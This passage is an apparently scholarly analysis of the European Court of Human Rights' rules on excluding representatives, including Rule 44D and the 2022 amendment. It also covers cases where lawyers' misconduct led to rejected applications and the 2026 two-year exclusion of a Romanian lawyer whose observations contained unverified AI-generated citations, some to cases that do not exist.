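To have the rights of representation restored, an excluded person must send the President a reasoned request. The President may grant it after consulting the Governments and bars concerned and, "as appropriate", the Chamber that proposed the exclusion. Those Governments and bars must be told if the rights are restored.

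### What Rule 44D leaves open

The rule does not list types of misconduct, so forgery, insults, missed deadlines and careless research could all count as "conduct". The President must judge whether the circumstances are exceptional. The rule also does not limit the conduct to what a lawyer does in Strasbourg. A Chamber must make a proposal, which suggests that the problem will usually arise in one of the Court's own cases, but a Chamber could conceivably rely on something the lawyer did in a national court.

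The rule sets no scale for how long an exclusion should last. The President can exclude a lawyer for a month or indefinitely, and the rule does not tie the length to the harm done, the lawyer's intentions or any earlier misconduct. Lawyers have to judge what to expect from previous decisions, and the Court has published little about them.

The rule sets no minimum waiting period for restoration, so on its wording an excluded lawyer could ask for it the day after the decision. The President has no deadline for answering and no express duty to explain a refusal, although the original exclusion decision must give reasons. The rule also gives no criteria, so a lawyer cannot tell from the text whether taking a course in legal research, apologising or waiting a year would count. A lawyer excluded for two years would need restoration mainly to return early, since the exclusion presumably ends by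 itself when the period is over.

Rule 44D provides no appeal. The excluded person can ask for restoration, but the request goes to the President of the Court, the same office that ordered the exclusion. (Whether this satisfies the standards that the Court applies to States is a separate question.)

The rule also does not require the Court to publish an exclusion. Rule 33 gives the public access to documents that the parties and third parties deposit in a case, but not to decisions by the President. The Registry chose to issue a press release about the 2026 exclusion, without naming the lawyer. Otherwise, only those involved might have known about it. People outside the Court therefore cannot be sure how many exclusions there have been under Rule 44D.

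The rule does not provide for provisional suspension either. While a Chamber collects comments, which can take months if there is a round of replies, the lawyer may keep representing other clients. The President of the Chamber can remove the lawyer from the current case under Rule 36 § 4 (c), but cannot use that rule to suspend them in cases before other Chambers.

Rule 31 also lets the Court depart from anything in Title II of the Rules, which includes Rules 36 and 44D, "for the consideration of a particular case", after consulting the parties where appropriate. A Chamber could perhaps rely on this to vary the procedure for removing a lawyer from one case. Relying on it for a general exclusion would be much harder to justify, because a general exclusion goes beyond a particular case.

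### Lawyers who act for Governments

Governments' lawyers can also mislead the Court or cite nonexistent judgments in the observations they file, but the three measures do not apply to them in the same way.

Rule 36 § 4 (b) covers the representative of "a party in the proceedings", which can be a State or an applicant. The President of the Chamber can therefore refuse a Government's observations, even though Rule 36 is headed "Representation of applicants". Removal under Rule 36 § 4 (c) applies only to someone who represents or assists "the applicant".

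Rule 44D is harder to interpret. It prohibits an excluded person from representing or assisting any party, so an excluded lawyer cannot act for a Government either. It is less certain that a lawyer can be excluded for misconduct while acting for a Government. The misconduct must be that of "the advocate" or, after a comma, of "the person appointed under Rule 36 § 4 (a)", a provision that deals only with applicants' representatives. If the words "appointed under Rule 36 § 4 (a)" apply to both "the advocate" and "the person", Government lawyers cannot be excluded under Rule 44D. If they apply only to "the person", as the comma suggests, "the advocate" could be any advocate, including one who assists a Government's Agent under Rule 35.

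The heading of Rule 44D, "Exclusion from representation or assisting before the Court", supports the wider reading, as does its place outside the rule on applicants' representation. But "the advocate" reads naturally as a reference back to the advocate described in Rule 36 § 4 (a), and Rule 44D does not mention Agents or advisers, who do most of a State's work in Strasbourg. On balance, the text seems wide enough to cover a private lawyer a Government hires for a case. An Agent who is a civil servant and not an advocate appears to fall outside it on either reading.

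The 2026 decision does not settle the matter, because the Romanian lawyer represented applicants. The English and French versions of the press release, neither of which binds the Court, differ on this point. In English, the Registry wrote that she could not represent or assist "litigants", which could include States, but in French it used *requérants*, meaning applicants.

### What changed in 2022

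Readers can use the 2021 edition of the European Court of Human Rights' Rules to compare the provisions before and after the amendment.

| Subject | Before 7 February 2022 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate submissions | Old Rule 44D: the President of the Chamber could exclude the representative from the proceedings, refuse the submissions or make any other order | Rule 36 § 4 (b): the power to exclude is gone, and the other two remain |
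| Removal in exceptional circumstances | Old Rule 36 § 4 (b): the representative could no longer act for "the applicant" | Rule 36 § 4 (c): the representative can no longer act for the applicant "in those proceedings" |
| Comments before removal | No requirement | The representative must have an opportunity to comment |
| Exclusion from all cases | No express power | New Rule 44D: the President of the Court may order it on a Chamber's proposal |
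| Reasons | No requirement for any of these measures | Required for a general exclusion and for the Chamber's proposal |
| Restoration | No provision | Possible on a reasoned request after a general exclusion |

The amendment gave the President of the Court a new power and reduced the powers of Presidents of Chambers. A President of a Chamber can still refuse observations for being too long, but can now remove the lawyer who wrote them only under the stricter rule. The amendment also benefited Governments, because the old power to exclude covered their representatives and no express power to remove a Government's representative from a single case has replaced it.

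The words "in those proceedings" rule out the reading of Rule 36 that the Court relied on when it permanently barred Nataliya Tselovalnichenko in 2018. Such a ban now requires a Chamber's proposal, comments from the bar and a reasoned decision under Rule 44D. The amendment did less for Tselovalnichenko herself, because only a person "excluded under paragraph 1" of Rule 44D may ask for restoration, and the Court had barred her under Rule 36. The President could treat a request from her in the same way, but the text does not require him to consider it.

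The Rules give the date of the amendment in footnotes but no reasons for it, and the Court does not appear to have explained it elsewhere. The 2018 ban is an obvious possible reason. Obreja had urged the Court to write rules on temporary and permanent bans, and the new text deals with several of her objections, including the uncertainty about who had made the decision. But the amendment came more than three years after the ban, and the judges also changed things that were not at issue in the Ukrainian case, such as the power to exclude someone for long-winded submissions. They may have been responding to the ban or to other cases that the Court never made public, or they may have wanted to tidy up two overlapping provisions.

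### Which version applied in November 2026?

The 15 September 2025 edition of the Rules of Court was probably still in force when the President excluded the Romanian lawyer. The European Court of Human Rights' website still listed it as the current edition in June 2026, and the French text on the site in August, *Règlement de la Cour* (2025), was the same edition. It changed only Rule 3bis, on judicial ethics, and Rule 9 § 4, on the functions of the President of the Court.

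Rule 44D is unlikely to have changed in substance, even if the judges brought a new edition of the rules into force between August and 13 November. The press release of 18 November refers to the rule's first three paragraphs by the same numbers as the 2025 text and describes the same conditions and steps.

However, the Court had consulted lawyers and other organisations that spring about amending Rule 36 and Rule 44, which governs third-party interventions. The proposals concerned children, people whose legal capacity has been restricted and people who are comparably vulnerable. They would let the President of the Section, after notifying the State of such a person's application, ask a Government to arrange for a national court, another authority or a bar association to appoint an independent representative. The President could also ask the Government to pay. A similar provision would cover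 vulnerable people who take part in a case as third parties.

The proposal would not have altered Rule 36 § 4 (b) or (c) or Rule 44D, but it could still matter when the Court removes a lawyer. At present, a child whose representative has to leave a case depends on someone finding another one. Under the proposal, the President of the Section could ask for a replacement to be appointed. The replacement would also be subject to removal and general exclusion, because the draft brought these appointments under Rule 36 § 4 (a), to which both powers refer.

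The CCBE (2026) supported the aim in its comments of 13 March but worried that the State defending the case might choose "compliant" representatives. It wanted the representative to be, in principle, a lawyer registered with a bar, and asked the Court to let applicants contest the choice. It also proposed that the representative should have to consult any lawyer the applicant had already chosen, and that the applicant's own instructions should come first if the applicant was capable of giving them.

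A coalition of 15 non-governmental organisations and two law offices went further and asked the Court not to adopt the amendments as drafted. Equality Now (2026), a women's rights organisation that joined the submission, reported on 7 April that the coalition objected to giving Governments a role in finding representatives for people suing them. The coalition argued that national procedures might already have failed the applicant, and could cause delays or deprive the applicant of a trusted lawyer. It suggested that the Court's Registry or the Council of Europe identify qualified lawyers and specialised organisations instead.

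The proposals had not appeared in the published Rules by August 2026.

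## When does the Court exclude the lawyer, and when does it reject the case?

When lawyers abuse the Court's procedure, the Court tends to reject the case and leave the lawyer free to bring others. This pattern is based on only three decisions, from 2021, 2023 and 2026, in which the Court rejected 22 applications over the conduct of six lawyers. There is no known exclusion of any of the six. In the 2023 decision the lawyers were the applicants, but in the other two, clients lost their cases because of what their lawyers had done.

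### The client answers for the lawyer

Applicants answer for their representatives because the Court normally assumes that a representative acts in the applicant's interests and on the applicant's instructions. A Chamber restated this principle in *Dmytro Mykolayovych Volozhanin against Ukraine and Ruslan Mykhaylovych Znakovan against Ukraine* (2026), citing the Grand Chamber's 2017 judgment in *Nagmetov v. Russia*. The Chamber gave three examples of cases the Court had rejected as an abuse because of something a representative did or failed to do.

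One of them, *Y.T. v. Bulgaria* (2024), shows how late this can happen. The applicant had complained that Bulgaria refused to recognise his gender reassignment. The authorities later recognised it, but the Court did not know this when it gave judgment. The Court later revised the judgment and rejected the application. According to the Court's admissibility guide, a Government can request a revision within six months of learning of such a fact, if it could not reasonably have known the fact earlier. The judges can also raise the question of abuse even if the Government has not complained.

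The Court may also reject complaints that the misconduct did not directly concern. In *Mamić v. Croatia* (2024), the applicants had manipulated proceedings in the Croatian courts. Their conduct directly concerned only one of several complaints about the fairness of those proceedings, but the Court rejected the applications in full.

A practical reason for holding applicants responsible is that the Court often deals with them only through their representatives and cannot easily find out who decided what. If blaming the lawyer were enough to save a case, applicants could file false claims at little risk. But the principle is harsh on a prisoner who cannot read English or French and depends on the lawyer to explain what the Court has asked.

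The Chamber answered that the applicant can, where appropriate, sue the representative for malpractice in the national courts. It did not discuss how this would work. One of the two applicants was a Ukrainian whose lawyer lived in France, so he might first have had to establish which country's courts could hear the claim. He would probably also have had to show what the lost case was worth and that the lawyer, rather than he, was responsible for the false information.

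### Eleven months or three?

The two applicants, Dmytro Volozhanin and Ruslan Znakovan, complained in 2021 about poor conditions in Ukrainian detention facilities and the lack of any effective way to complain about them in Ukraine. The applicants had different lawyers, and the Chamber joined their cases because the cases raised similar issues.

According to Volozhanin's application form, he had spent 11 months in the Kyiv pre-trial detention facility, from 11 February 2020 to 6 January 2021. The facility's records showed that he did not arrive until 4 October 2020, so he had spent about three months there.

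Znakovan's form, dated 7 June 2021, stated that he had been in Vinnytsya Prison since 9 August 2018 and was still there, in cell no. 65. The prison's records showed that he had arrived on 17 August 2018 and left on 11 May 2021, almost a month before his lawyer signed the form.

Some of these errors could have come from the authorities' paperwork. Both lawyers had obtained certificates before applying. The certificate from Kyiv mentioned a court ruling of 11 February 2020 as the basis for Volozhanin's transfer, and a careless reader could have mistaken that date for the date he arrived. Znakovan's starting date came from a certificate that the prison had issued on 29 April 2021, when he was still there. His lawyer may not have checked whether he had since left.

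That explanation works less well for Volozhanin. His form also listed 34 days in one cell, three months in another and the remaining time in a third. The first two periods alone add up to more than his whole stay. Someone had therefore supplied details that did not fit the records, as well as a wrong date.

The Ukrainian Government asked the Court to reject both applications as an abuse, arguing that the men must have known where they were. Neither lawyer addressed the accusation. Volozhanin's lawyer sent a brief reply maintaining the complaint about conditions. Znakovan's lawyer changed the dates to match the Government's without explaining the error. He also filed observations largely identical to those he had submitted for other clients, and responded in them to arguments the Government had not made.

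### Which facts belong to the "very core" of a case?

The Court does not reject an application over every false or missing fact. When an applicant has withheld information, the Court considers whether this was intentional, whether the information concerned "the very core of the case", and whether the applicant has given a sufficient explanation.

Volozhanin and Znakovan had put false facts in their forms from the start. The Chamber considered that this normally calls for a stricter response than withholding information, and arguably for a lower standard of proof. It still used the existing criteria as a guide, asking whether the facts were untrue and central to the case, whether anyone had explained them, and whether the conduct was intentional.

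The Court had never defined the "very core", so the Chamber went through earlier cases to find out what they had in common. These are some of its examples:

| Case | What was wrong or missing | Part of the very core? |
|---|---|---|
| *Streltov v. Moldova* (2010) | The authorities had complied in full with the judgment whose non-enforcement was the subject of the complaint | Yes |
| *Vartic and Others v. Moldova* (2011) | The authorities had complied with the judgments, but the complaint was about delay | No |
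| *Šumbera v. the Czech Republic* (2013) | The applicant claimed ten months of losses from rent control but had received market rent for six of them | Yes |
| *Bulea v. Romania* (2013) | The applicant had left prison two months after applying | No |
| *Taşdemir v. Turkey* (2025) | The applicant had lost less time in education than he or she claimed | Yes |
| *Çağil v. Türkiye* (2025) | A misquotation of a Constitutional Court decision | No |

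The two Moldovan cases show that a State's compliance with a judgment can matter in one case and not in another. Full compliance largely resolves a complaint that the State has not obeyed a judgment, but it does not undo the delay if the complaint is about how long the State took.

The Chamber drew a general test from these cases. A fact belongs to the very core if it could decisively influence the Court's ruling on admissibility, the merits or just satisfaction (the money the Court can order a State to pay a successful applicant). The Chamber left the exact boundaries to future cases.

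Both men's dates met this test. The length of detention helps determine whether the conditions were bad enough to violate Article 3 of the Convention, which prohibits inhuman or degrading treatment. It also affects the amount of any award. If the Government had not noticed the error, the Court would have compensated Volozhanin for 11 months instead of three.

Znakovan had overstated his detention by just over a month out of almost three years, but he had claimed that it was continuing. The Chamber explained that in such a case the Court would have calculated the award up to the date of its own judgment, long after he had left detention. His error could therefore have cost the State much more than a month's compensation. This also best distinguishes his case from *Bulea*, where the applicant really was in prison when he applied, although the Chamber did not make that comparison.

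### Why a false citation is different

The reference to *Çağil* matters for lawyers who use AI because misquoting a court decision resembles the errors AI tools produce. If misquoting a constitutional court does not affect the very core of a case, citing an invented Strasbourg judgment may not either. The client's case would then continue, and the Court would have to respond by rejecting the observations or acting against the lawyer.

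There is a good reason to treat facts and citations differently. Usually only the applicant and the authorities know when a prisoner entered a cell, so the judges have to rely on what they are told. But the judges can look up their own case-law, so a false citation may waste their time, but it should not lead them to decide a case based on a judgment that does not exist.

However, the Chamber's reasoning on the detention dates supports the opposite view. It assessed the false dates by asking what would have happened if nobody had noticed them. By that test, a convincing invented precedent could also influence a judgment, especially on a point where the real case-law was unclear. The Chamber did not have to address this, because the two applications contained false dates, not false citations. It mentioned *Çağil* only in a list of examples.

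*Çağil* is also a narrow precedent. It involved a misquotation of a national decision, and the Chamber did not suggest that the decision was fictitious or that the observations contained many such errors.

Some court decisions are facts in the case as well as legal authorities. In *Buzinger v. Slovakia* (2015), the Court considered it directly relevant that a national court had already found a violation of the applicant's rights and awarded compensation. Inventing or concealing a ruling in the client's own case could therefore affect the very core of the case. Inventing a Strasbourg judgment about somebody else is much less likely to do so.

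The Court could also rely on its general definition of abuse, since dozens of false references might hinder its work even if none could change the outcome. But rejecting the case would be a severe penalty for an applicant with a sound complaint whose lawyer had trusted a chatbot.

### How the Chamber inferred an intention to mislead

The Chamber had no direct evidence that Volozhanin, Znakovan or their lawyers had lied. It inferred intent from the circumstances, beginning with their failure to explain the discrepancy. Explanations can make a considerable difference. In *Georgian Labour Party v. Georgia* (2007), the Court continued with a case after the party's chairperson apologised for his conduct and promised to respect the Court.

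The Chamber also expected more because both applicants had professional lawyers from the beginning. It referred to the lawyers' professional duties and commercial interests, and reasoned that professional help should make a mere mistake less likely. The false statements concerned dates, which require no legal skill to get right. One lawyer had represented hundreds of applicants in Strasbourg and the other dozens, mostly in cases about detention conditions, so they would have known that longer detention usually means a larger award.

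The Chamber gave particular weight to the number of similar cases. Poor detention conditions are a structural problem in Ukraine. Since a leading judgment on the subject in January 2020, the Court had found related violations in more than 800 applications, and it had registered over 300 more applications since the start of 2025. Because its case-law is well established, the Court does not always ask the parties for observations in these cases, so a false date on a form may go unchallenged. The Chamber did not think the Government alone should have to catch such errors.

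These are good reasons to demand accuracy from lawyers, but weaker evidence of what the two applicants intended. The men presumably knew their own dates, and the lawyers knew how dates affect compensation. The Chamber combined this knowledge without establishing that any one person had all of it. It also drew "strong unfavourable inferences" from the applicants' failure to explain, although it had communicated with them only through the lawyers and did not ask whether the lawyers had told them about the Government's accusation.

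The seven judges unanimously rejected both applications, so they never considered whether the conditions in which Znakovan had really spent almost 33 months violated the Convention. They announced no measure against either lawyer.

### "Systematic or otherwise aggravated" conduct

In paragraph 40 of the decision, the Chamber reserved the right to go further and exclude a representative under Rule 44D if the conduct was "systematic or otherwise aggravated". That phrase does not appear in the rule.

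"Systematic" suggests repeated misconduct, while "otherwise aggravated" could cover a single serious case. The Chamber did not define either term or explain why the two lawyers before it fell short. It noted that one of them reused his observations, but it did not find that either lawyer had repeatedly given false dates. The Chamber could have sent the President of the Court a separate proposal without mentioning it in the decision, although nothing suggests that it did.

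The Chamber cited the Court's *Ferrara and Others v. Italy (dec.)* (2023) for the warning about exclusion. The three applicants were Italian lawyers complaining on their own behalf about unpaid legal fees. Their clients had won compensation under an Italian law, the Pinto Act, because other court cases had taken too long. When the State did not pay, the lawyers went back to court for orders to enforce the awards. The judges in those proceedings awarded the legal fees directly to the lawyers because they had advanced the costs for their clients. When the State did not pay the fees either, the lawyers applied to Strasbourg.

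The Court found that the lawyers had split up the enforcement proceedings to collect more fees. They did this in two ways:

- The first and second lawyers requested separate orders for different people who had won compensation in the same decision. In at least 39 cases, the first lawyer also requested one order for his client and another for himself, although he seemed to know that one would have been enough.
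- The second and third lawyers requested separate orders for two sums that the same judgment had awarded to the same person. That person was the second lawyer, whom the third was representing.

The lawyers filed these requests at the same time and could not explain why they needed so many. Each additional case could bring another award of fees. It also gave the Italian courts more work, which added to the kind of delay for which the lawyers were enforcing compensation.

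The second and third lawyers did the same in Strasbourg. They lodged separate, identical applications about the enforcement of the same decisions, did not tell the Court that the applications were connected, and claimed compensation and costs in each. The first lawyer lodged only one application, but the Court still found that he had abused his right to apply, because he was asking for compensation for problems arising from his own misuse of the Italian courts. It rejected all 19 applications.

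In paragraph 66 the Court warned lawyers generally that an "abusive or negligent application" damages the credibility of lawyers' work, and that those who file such applications systematically may face exclusion under Rule 36 § 4 (c) or Rule 44D. Because the warning covers negligence, the risk could extend beyond dishonest lawyers to those who repeatedly fail to check their work.

The Registry's summary of *Ferrara* mentions no exclusion, and none appears to have followed. This is surprising if "systematic" just means frequent, since the Court had found a deliberate practice across dozens of Italian cases and several applications in Strasbourg. The reason may be that the lawyers were themselves the applicants. A general exclusion would have stopped them from representing others, but Rule 44D does not take away a person's right to bring their own case, so rejecting the applications dealt with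 the immediate problem more directly.

The Court also rejected the case when it faced an even larger campaign. In *Zambrano v. France* (2021), the applicant had used his website and YouTube to encourage people to send the Court standardised, automatically generated application forms. Almost 18,000 arrived. His stated aims included paralysing the Court and gaining leverage to negotiate with it. The Court's admissibility guide reports that the Court found an abuse but does not mention any ban, though a guide on admissibility would not necessarily record one.

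### A form signed after the applicant's death

Forgery is a more obvious candidate for "otherwise aggravated" conduct, since a single forged document can deceive the Court. The Court dealt with a forged document in *Pavlov v. Russia* (2021), ten months before the judges rewrote the rules on exclusion.

Dmitriy Pavlov had complained about the conditions of his detention in St Petersburg. The Russian Government offered him 6,750 euros to end the case. On 15 March 2019 the Court received a form accepting the offer, apparently signed by Pavlov on 6 March. The envelope had no prison stamps, and the return address was his lawyer's bar association. A Committee of three judges relied on the form and struck out the application in April 2020, along with several others.

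Pavlov had died on 26 February 2019, eight days before the date on the form. The Court learned of the deception because his mother wrote to the Russian Government to ask for the money, and the Government sent the Court her letter and the death certificate. In November 2020 the Court restored the case to its list. It gave the lawyer until 4 January 2021 to explain the signature, but she did not respond.

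The Committee concluded that someone must have forged the form. Having no plausible explanation, it assumed the lawyer had known of her client's death and found that she had intended to mislead the Court. It rejected the application as an abuse.

The evidence against the lawyer was stronger than in *Volozhanin and Znakovan*. The form was certainly false, the envelope linked it to her professional address, and the Court had asked her a specific question. She could still have unknowingly passed on a form that somebody else had signed, but she did not offer that explanation. The Committee did not say who had forged the signature.

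Pavlov could not have taken part in the deception, yet his application failed because of it. His mother, whose letter had exposed the forgery, was left without the award. The Committee considered it unnecessary to decide whether she could have continued the case in his place.

The Committee cited Rule 44D only to support its statement that representatives have a particular responsibility not to make misleading submissions. The old rule allowed exclusion from the case at hand, but that would have achieved little because the applicant was dead and the case was ending. Tselovalnichenko had also applied in the names of dead people, but the Court banned her over problems in a number of applications, whereas the *Pavlov* decision concerned only one.

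### Are there other exclusions?

A limited web search found only two general exclusions, in 2018 and 2026, and no order removing a representative from a single case, before or after the 2022 amendment. The search did not cover HUDOC, so there may be others of either kind. The 2018 bar was permanent and the 2026 bar was for two years, but two cases are too few to show what the Court normally does.

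Even a full search of HUDOC might not answer the question. The Court does not have to publish exclusions, and after the 2018 ban its Press Unit mentioned earlier decisions without identifying them. A lawyer's removal from a single case could be even harder to find, because a later judgment might show only that the applicant had a new lawyer.

Published decisions can identify troubling conduct without revealing whether the lawyer faced any consequences. To illustrate the rules on representation, the Registry's guide cites a 2025 decision in two Croatian cases, those of Darko Špehar and Danijel Gojković, whose lawyer had failed to keep in touch with them and did not tell the Court in good time that they had died. The guide does not report any action against the lawyer.

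## What did the Romanian lawyer do, and how did the Court reason?

The lawyer filed observations that she had drafted with AI tools and not checked properly. Almost everything the public knows about her exclusion comes from a two-page press release that the European Court of Human Rights issued on 18 November 2026, five days after the decision. The Registry summarised the Chamber's reasoning in the release but did not publish the decision, name the lawyer or identify the case.

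### Three kinds of error

The Chamber found numerous errors about the Court's case-law in the observations, and the Registry listed three kinds.

Some of the cases did not exist. Searching HUDOC for an invented case name usually returns nothing, and searching for an invented application number returns either nothing or a different case. A real case can also fail one of these searches, so it helps to try both. HUDOC may spell a Ukrainian or Bulgarian surname differently or use initials, as in *Y.T. v. Bulgaria*, and anyone can mistype a digit in an application number.

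The lawyer also cited fictitious paragraphs in genuine judgments and decisions. The Registry did not say whether he or she had cited paragraph numbers that did not exist, attributed invented text to real paragraphs, or both. A search by case name won't catch these errors because the case is real, so a lawyer checking the citation has to open the text and find the paragraph. The Court numbers its paragraphs, so a reference to § 112 of a judgment that ends at § 90 is false. If the paragraph exists but doesn't contain the quoted words, searching the document for a distinctive phrase will show whether they come from another part of it. Translation can complicate this search, because some judgments exist only in English or only in French and a lawyer's own translation won't reproduce the official wording, though the meaning should still match.

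Finally, she cited real case-law that was irrelevant to her point or that "plainly contradicted" it. The name, number and paragraph in such a citation may all be correct. HUDOC lists each judgment's outcome and the Convention articles involved, so checking it can catch the most obvious mistakes, such as citing a judgment that found no violation as an example of one. To catch the others, somebody has to read the passage and check whose view it expresses. The Court usually summarises each side's arguments before giving its own assessment, so a sentence from a Government's argument can look like a ruling when quoted alone.

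In *Streltov v. Moldova*, for example, the Court held that a State's full compliance with a judgment was at the very core of a complaint about non-compliance. A lawyer who cited the case to show that an applicant may choose not to mention that compliance would be citing a real case for the opposite of what the Court decided.

Lawyers misused precedents in this way long before chatbots existed. They also often disagree in good faith about what a judgment supports, and may argue by analogy from a case with quite different facts. The Registry gave no examples from the observations, so outsiders cannot judge how clear these errors were.

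### "Inaccuracies" and "citation errors"

The lawyer acknowledged that she had used AI tools and described the mistakes as "inaccuracies" and "citation errors". Those words would suit a wrong date or a mistyped application number, where the law is right and only the reference needs correcting, but not an invented case. An invented case has no correct reference, and any argument that depended on it has lost its support.

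The Chamber rejected her description and found a pattern of "numerous, repeated, substantive errors" rather than isolated citation mistakes. The Registry did not say how many references the observations contained, how many were wrong or how many cases were entirely fictitious. "Repeated" could mean that the same false reference appeared several times or that the same type of mistake recurred. In the French version of the press release, the Court described the observations as *remplies d'erreurs* (full of errors), which suggests a high proportion.

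The Registry did not name the AI tools or describe how she had used them. She may have asked a general chatbot to write the whole text, or used a legal research product to add authorities to her own arguments. Hodea (2026) wrote in *O avocată din România, interzisă doi ani la CEDO din cauza AI-ului*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Cotidianul, that she admitted using AI when confronted with the Chamber's findings. That is plausible, but the Registry did not say when she admitted it.

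### The duty to check

The Chamber relied on Romania's Legal Profession Act (Law no. 51/1995), on the rules governing the profession and on the Court's case-law. It noted that lawyers must act as reasonably competent professionals and, before the Court, show "a high level of professional prudence". The Registry's admissibility guide takes the latter standard from *Ferrara*.

The Chamber concluded from this general duty that the lawyer should have independently and carefully checked all AI-generated case-law references and arguments against authoritative sources such as HUDOC before filing her observations.

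This is a demanding standard. The lawyer must check every reference, not just a sample. Asking the chatbot whether its citations are real is hardly an independent check, since it may confirm its own mistake. The duty also covers arguments, so the lawyer must check both that each case exists and that it supports the point. The check must come before filing, so a lawyer who sends a corrected version after the Court complains has already breached the duty, although a prompt correction might count in the lawyer's favour.

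Law no. 51/1995 is the basic statute of the Romanian legal profession. In *Revista avocatul* (2025), the magazine of the Romanian National Bar Association (UNBR), the association's president marked the law's thirtieth anniversary by calling it the foundation on which Romania had rebuilt the profession. The Registry did not cite a particular article of the law or suggest that it contains anything about AI. The Chamber seems to have used the law to show that the lawyer already had a duty of competence in Romania, so the Court was not imposing a new obligation on her.

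The English and French versions of the press release differ on whether she broke Romanian rules. According to the English text, her conduct fell short of duties "imposed by the Court", which are "also found in domestic law". According to the French text, she had not met duties that national law and the Court both required of her. A Romanian disciplinary body might read the French text as finding that she breached national law, and the English text as finding only that she breached the Court's standards. Neither text would bind the disciplinary body, and the reasoned decision may be clearer.

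The Registry did not refer to any practice direction or other Court guidance to parties on AI. By the Registry's account, the Chamber did not need a special rule because the ordinary duty of competence already covered AI output. This approach has the advantage of applying to any tool, including future ones. But the press release leaves open whether lawyers must tell the Court that they have used AI, and whether they may put an applicant's confidential file into a chatbot.

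### Lawyers may still use AI

The Chamber faulted the lawyer for submitting AI output without verifying it, not for using AI. Its instructions on how to check AI-generated references would make little sense if lawyers were not allowed to generate them, and the Registry's title refers to "unverified AI-generated citations". The Registry also did not report any criticism of her for failing to disclose her use of AI tools.

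Some headlines blurred the reason for the ban. The title of So's (2026) article in Canadian Lawyer, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*, gave AI use as the reason, although the article explained that the lawyer had failed to check the draft. The Irish Times' headline, *Lawyer barred from European court over 'numerous' errors in submissions* (2026), put the errors first, which is closer to what the Chamber found.

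Under the Chamber's reasoning, a lawyer would also have broken this duty by copying invented citations from a colleague's old file. Letting a chatbot write every sentence would have been acceptable under the duty if the lawyer had then read each cited judgment and corrected the text.

A ban on AI would also have affected many people. UNBR's *Brosura conferinta Apararea avocaturii la frontiera digitala* (2025), a brochure from a conference on defending the legal profession in the digital age, quotes one speaker, Daniel Fenechiu, as saying that ChatGPT is the friend of many lawyers. He said this about a year and a half before the exclusion.

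### References that nobody had checked

The lawyer admitted that she had not sufficiently checked all the case-law she cited. The Chamber called this an understatement and found that for certain references she had made "no checks whatsoever".

The Chamber inferred this partly from the errors. Many were repetitive, and a cursory check of HUDOC would have revealed them. The inference is convincing for fictitious cases, because a lawyer who had searched HUDOC for the name and number would have found nothing and had little reason to keep the reference. It is weaker for real cases that did not support her argument, because she might have done a poor check, confirming that such a case existed without reading it. The Chamber limited its finding to "certain" references, so it did not need to show that she had checked nothing.

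The finding makes her conduct more serious than if she had checked the references and missed the errors. It also suggests that the Chamber thought she was still playing down the problem when she replied. But the Chamber's reasoning, as published, is based on carelessness, and the Registry reported no finding that she knew the references were false or wanted to deceive the judges.

### The harm to the administration of justice

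The Chamber also concluded that the lawyer had caused "prejudice to the administration of justice". It gave three reasons:

- the Court had spent considerable time verifying the observations;
- it had to start proceedings under Rule 44D;
- it had to correspond extensively with others involved.

The Chamber considered this work incompatible with the Court's real functions under the Convention.

The best evidence of harm is the time the Registry's lawyers spent checking the citations. Proving that a case does not exist can take longer than inventing it, because someone has to search under different spellings and numbers. The lawyers could have spent those hours on the tens of thousands of other pending cases.

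The other two burdens are less persuasive evidence of harm, because they arose from the Court's decision to consider excluding her. Every proposal under Rule 44D requires the Court to write to the lawyer, the Government and the bar. If those burdens alone could show harm, the Court could justify any exclusion by pointing to the work of ordering it. But the Chamber listed them together with the verification, and the Registry did not indicate how much weight each had.

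According to the Registry's summary, the harm was extra work for the Court. The Registry did not report that any judge had believed a false citation, that the errors had delayed the case by any specific length of time, or that the applicants had lost anything. The Government's lawyers may have wasted time looking for the invented cases, but the Registry did not mention this.

### "Exceptional circumstances"

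The Chamber found many substantive errors, a breach of professional duties, references that the lawyer had never checked and harm to the Court's work. It concluded, "all things considered", that her conduct met the "exceptional circumstances" threshold in Rule 44D.

The rule requires both exceptional circumstances and conduct that warrants exclusion. In the Registry's summary, the Chamber treated these conditions as nearly the same, because the conduct itself made the circumstances exceptional. That reading is natural when one lawyer's observations are the only problem, but it makes "exceptional" depend on how bad the conduct was, and the Registry did not explain where the Chamber drew the line.

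It is therefore difficult to predict how the Court would treat a milder case. A lawyer who filed one invented citation among 40 good ones, admitted it immediately and sent a corrected text the same week would probably keep the right to appear, because the Chamber emphasised a pattern. A lawyer with ten invented citations and a full apology would be a harder case, because the public does not know whether the Chamber gave most weight to the number of errors, the missing checks or the attempt to minimise the errors. The Registry did not use the phrase "systematic or otherwise aggravated", which another Chamber had used to describe conduct that could lead to exclusion.

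### Who took part in the decision

The President of the Court approved the Chamber's proposal, and the Registry did not report any separate reasons from the President. The table shows whom the Court involved.

| Person or body | Did the Court invite comments? | Did they comment? | Did the Court inform them of the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lawyer | Yes | Apparently | Yes, with the reasons |
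| Romanian Government | Yes | Apparently | Yes |
| Romanian National Bar Association | Yes | Apparently | Yes |
| Iași Bar Association | Yes | No | Yes |
| The applicants | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |
| The second representative | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The lawyer apparently belongs to the Iași bar, since the Court approached that association. The Registry said only that the bar had failed to comment. It did not confirm the lawyer's membership or explain why the bar did not comment.

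None of the comments is public, so the national bar may have defended her, supported the exclusion or asked for a shorter one. The Registry did not identify the State that the applicants were complaining about. If it was Romania, the Government had a chance to comment on whether to exclude the lawyer opposing it in the case.

### What the exclusion covers

The exclusion covers pending as well as future cases, so the lawyer must stop representing the applicants whose observations led to the decision and any other clients she has before the Court. The Registry did not report how many clients are affected or what the Court has told them. If the period runs from the date of the decision, it will end in November 2028, unless the President restores her rights earlier.

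The second representative can continue to act. The Registry attributed the faulty observations to the excluded lawyer alone, which is probably why the Court did not exclude her colleague. It is not known whether the colleague had read the observations before the excluded lawyer filed them.

The Registry also did not say what happened to the observations. The Chamber could have refused them, disregarded the false references or let the second representative file a new version. The Registry did not report that the Chamber had rejected the application, so the applicants may still receive a ruling on their complaint, but the public cannot follow the case without knowing its name.

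### Reactions and missing information

Early press coverage mostly repeated the press release. The Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес summarised the Chamber's findings in *Вигадані ШІ рішення коштували адвокату права виступати в ЄСПЛ* (2026) and noted that the lawyer could later seek restoration. The article did not mention the permanent ban the Court had imposed on a Ukrainian lawyer eight years earlier.

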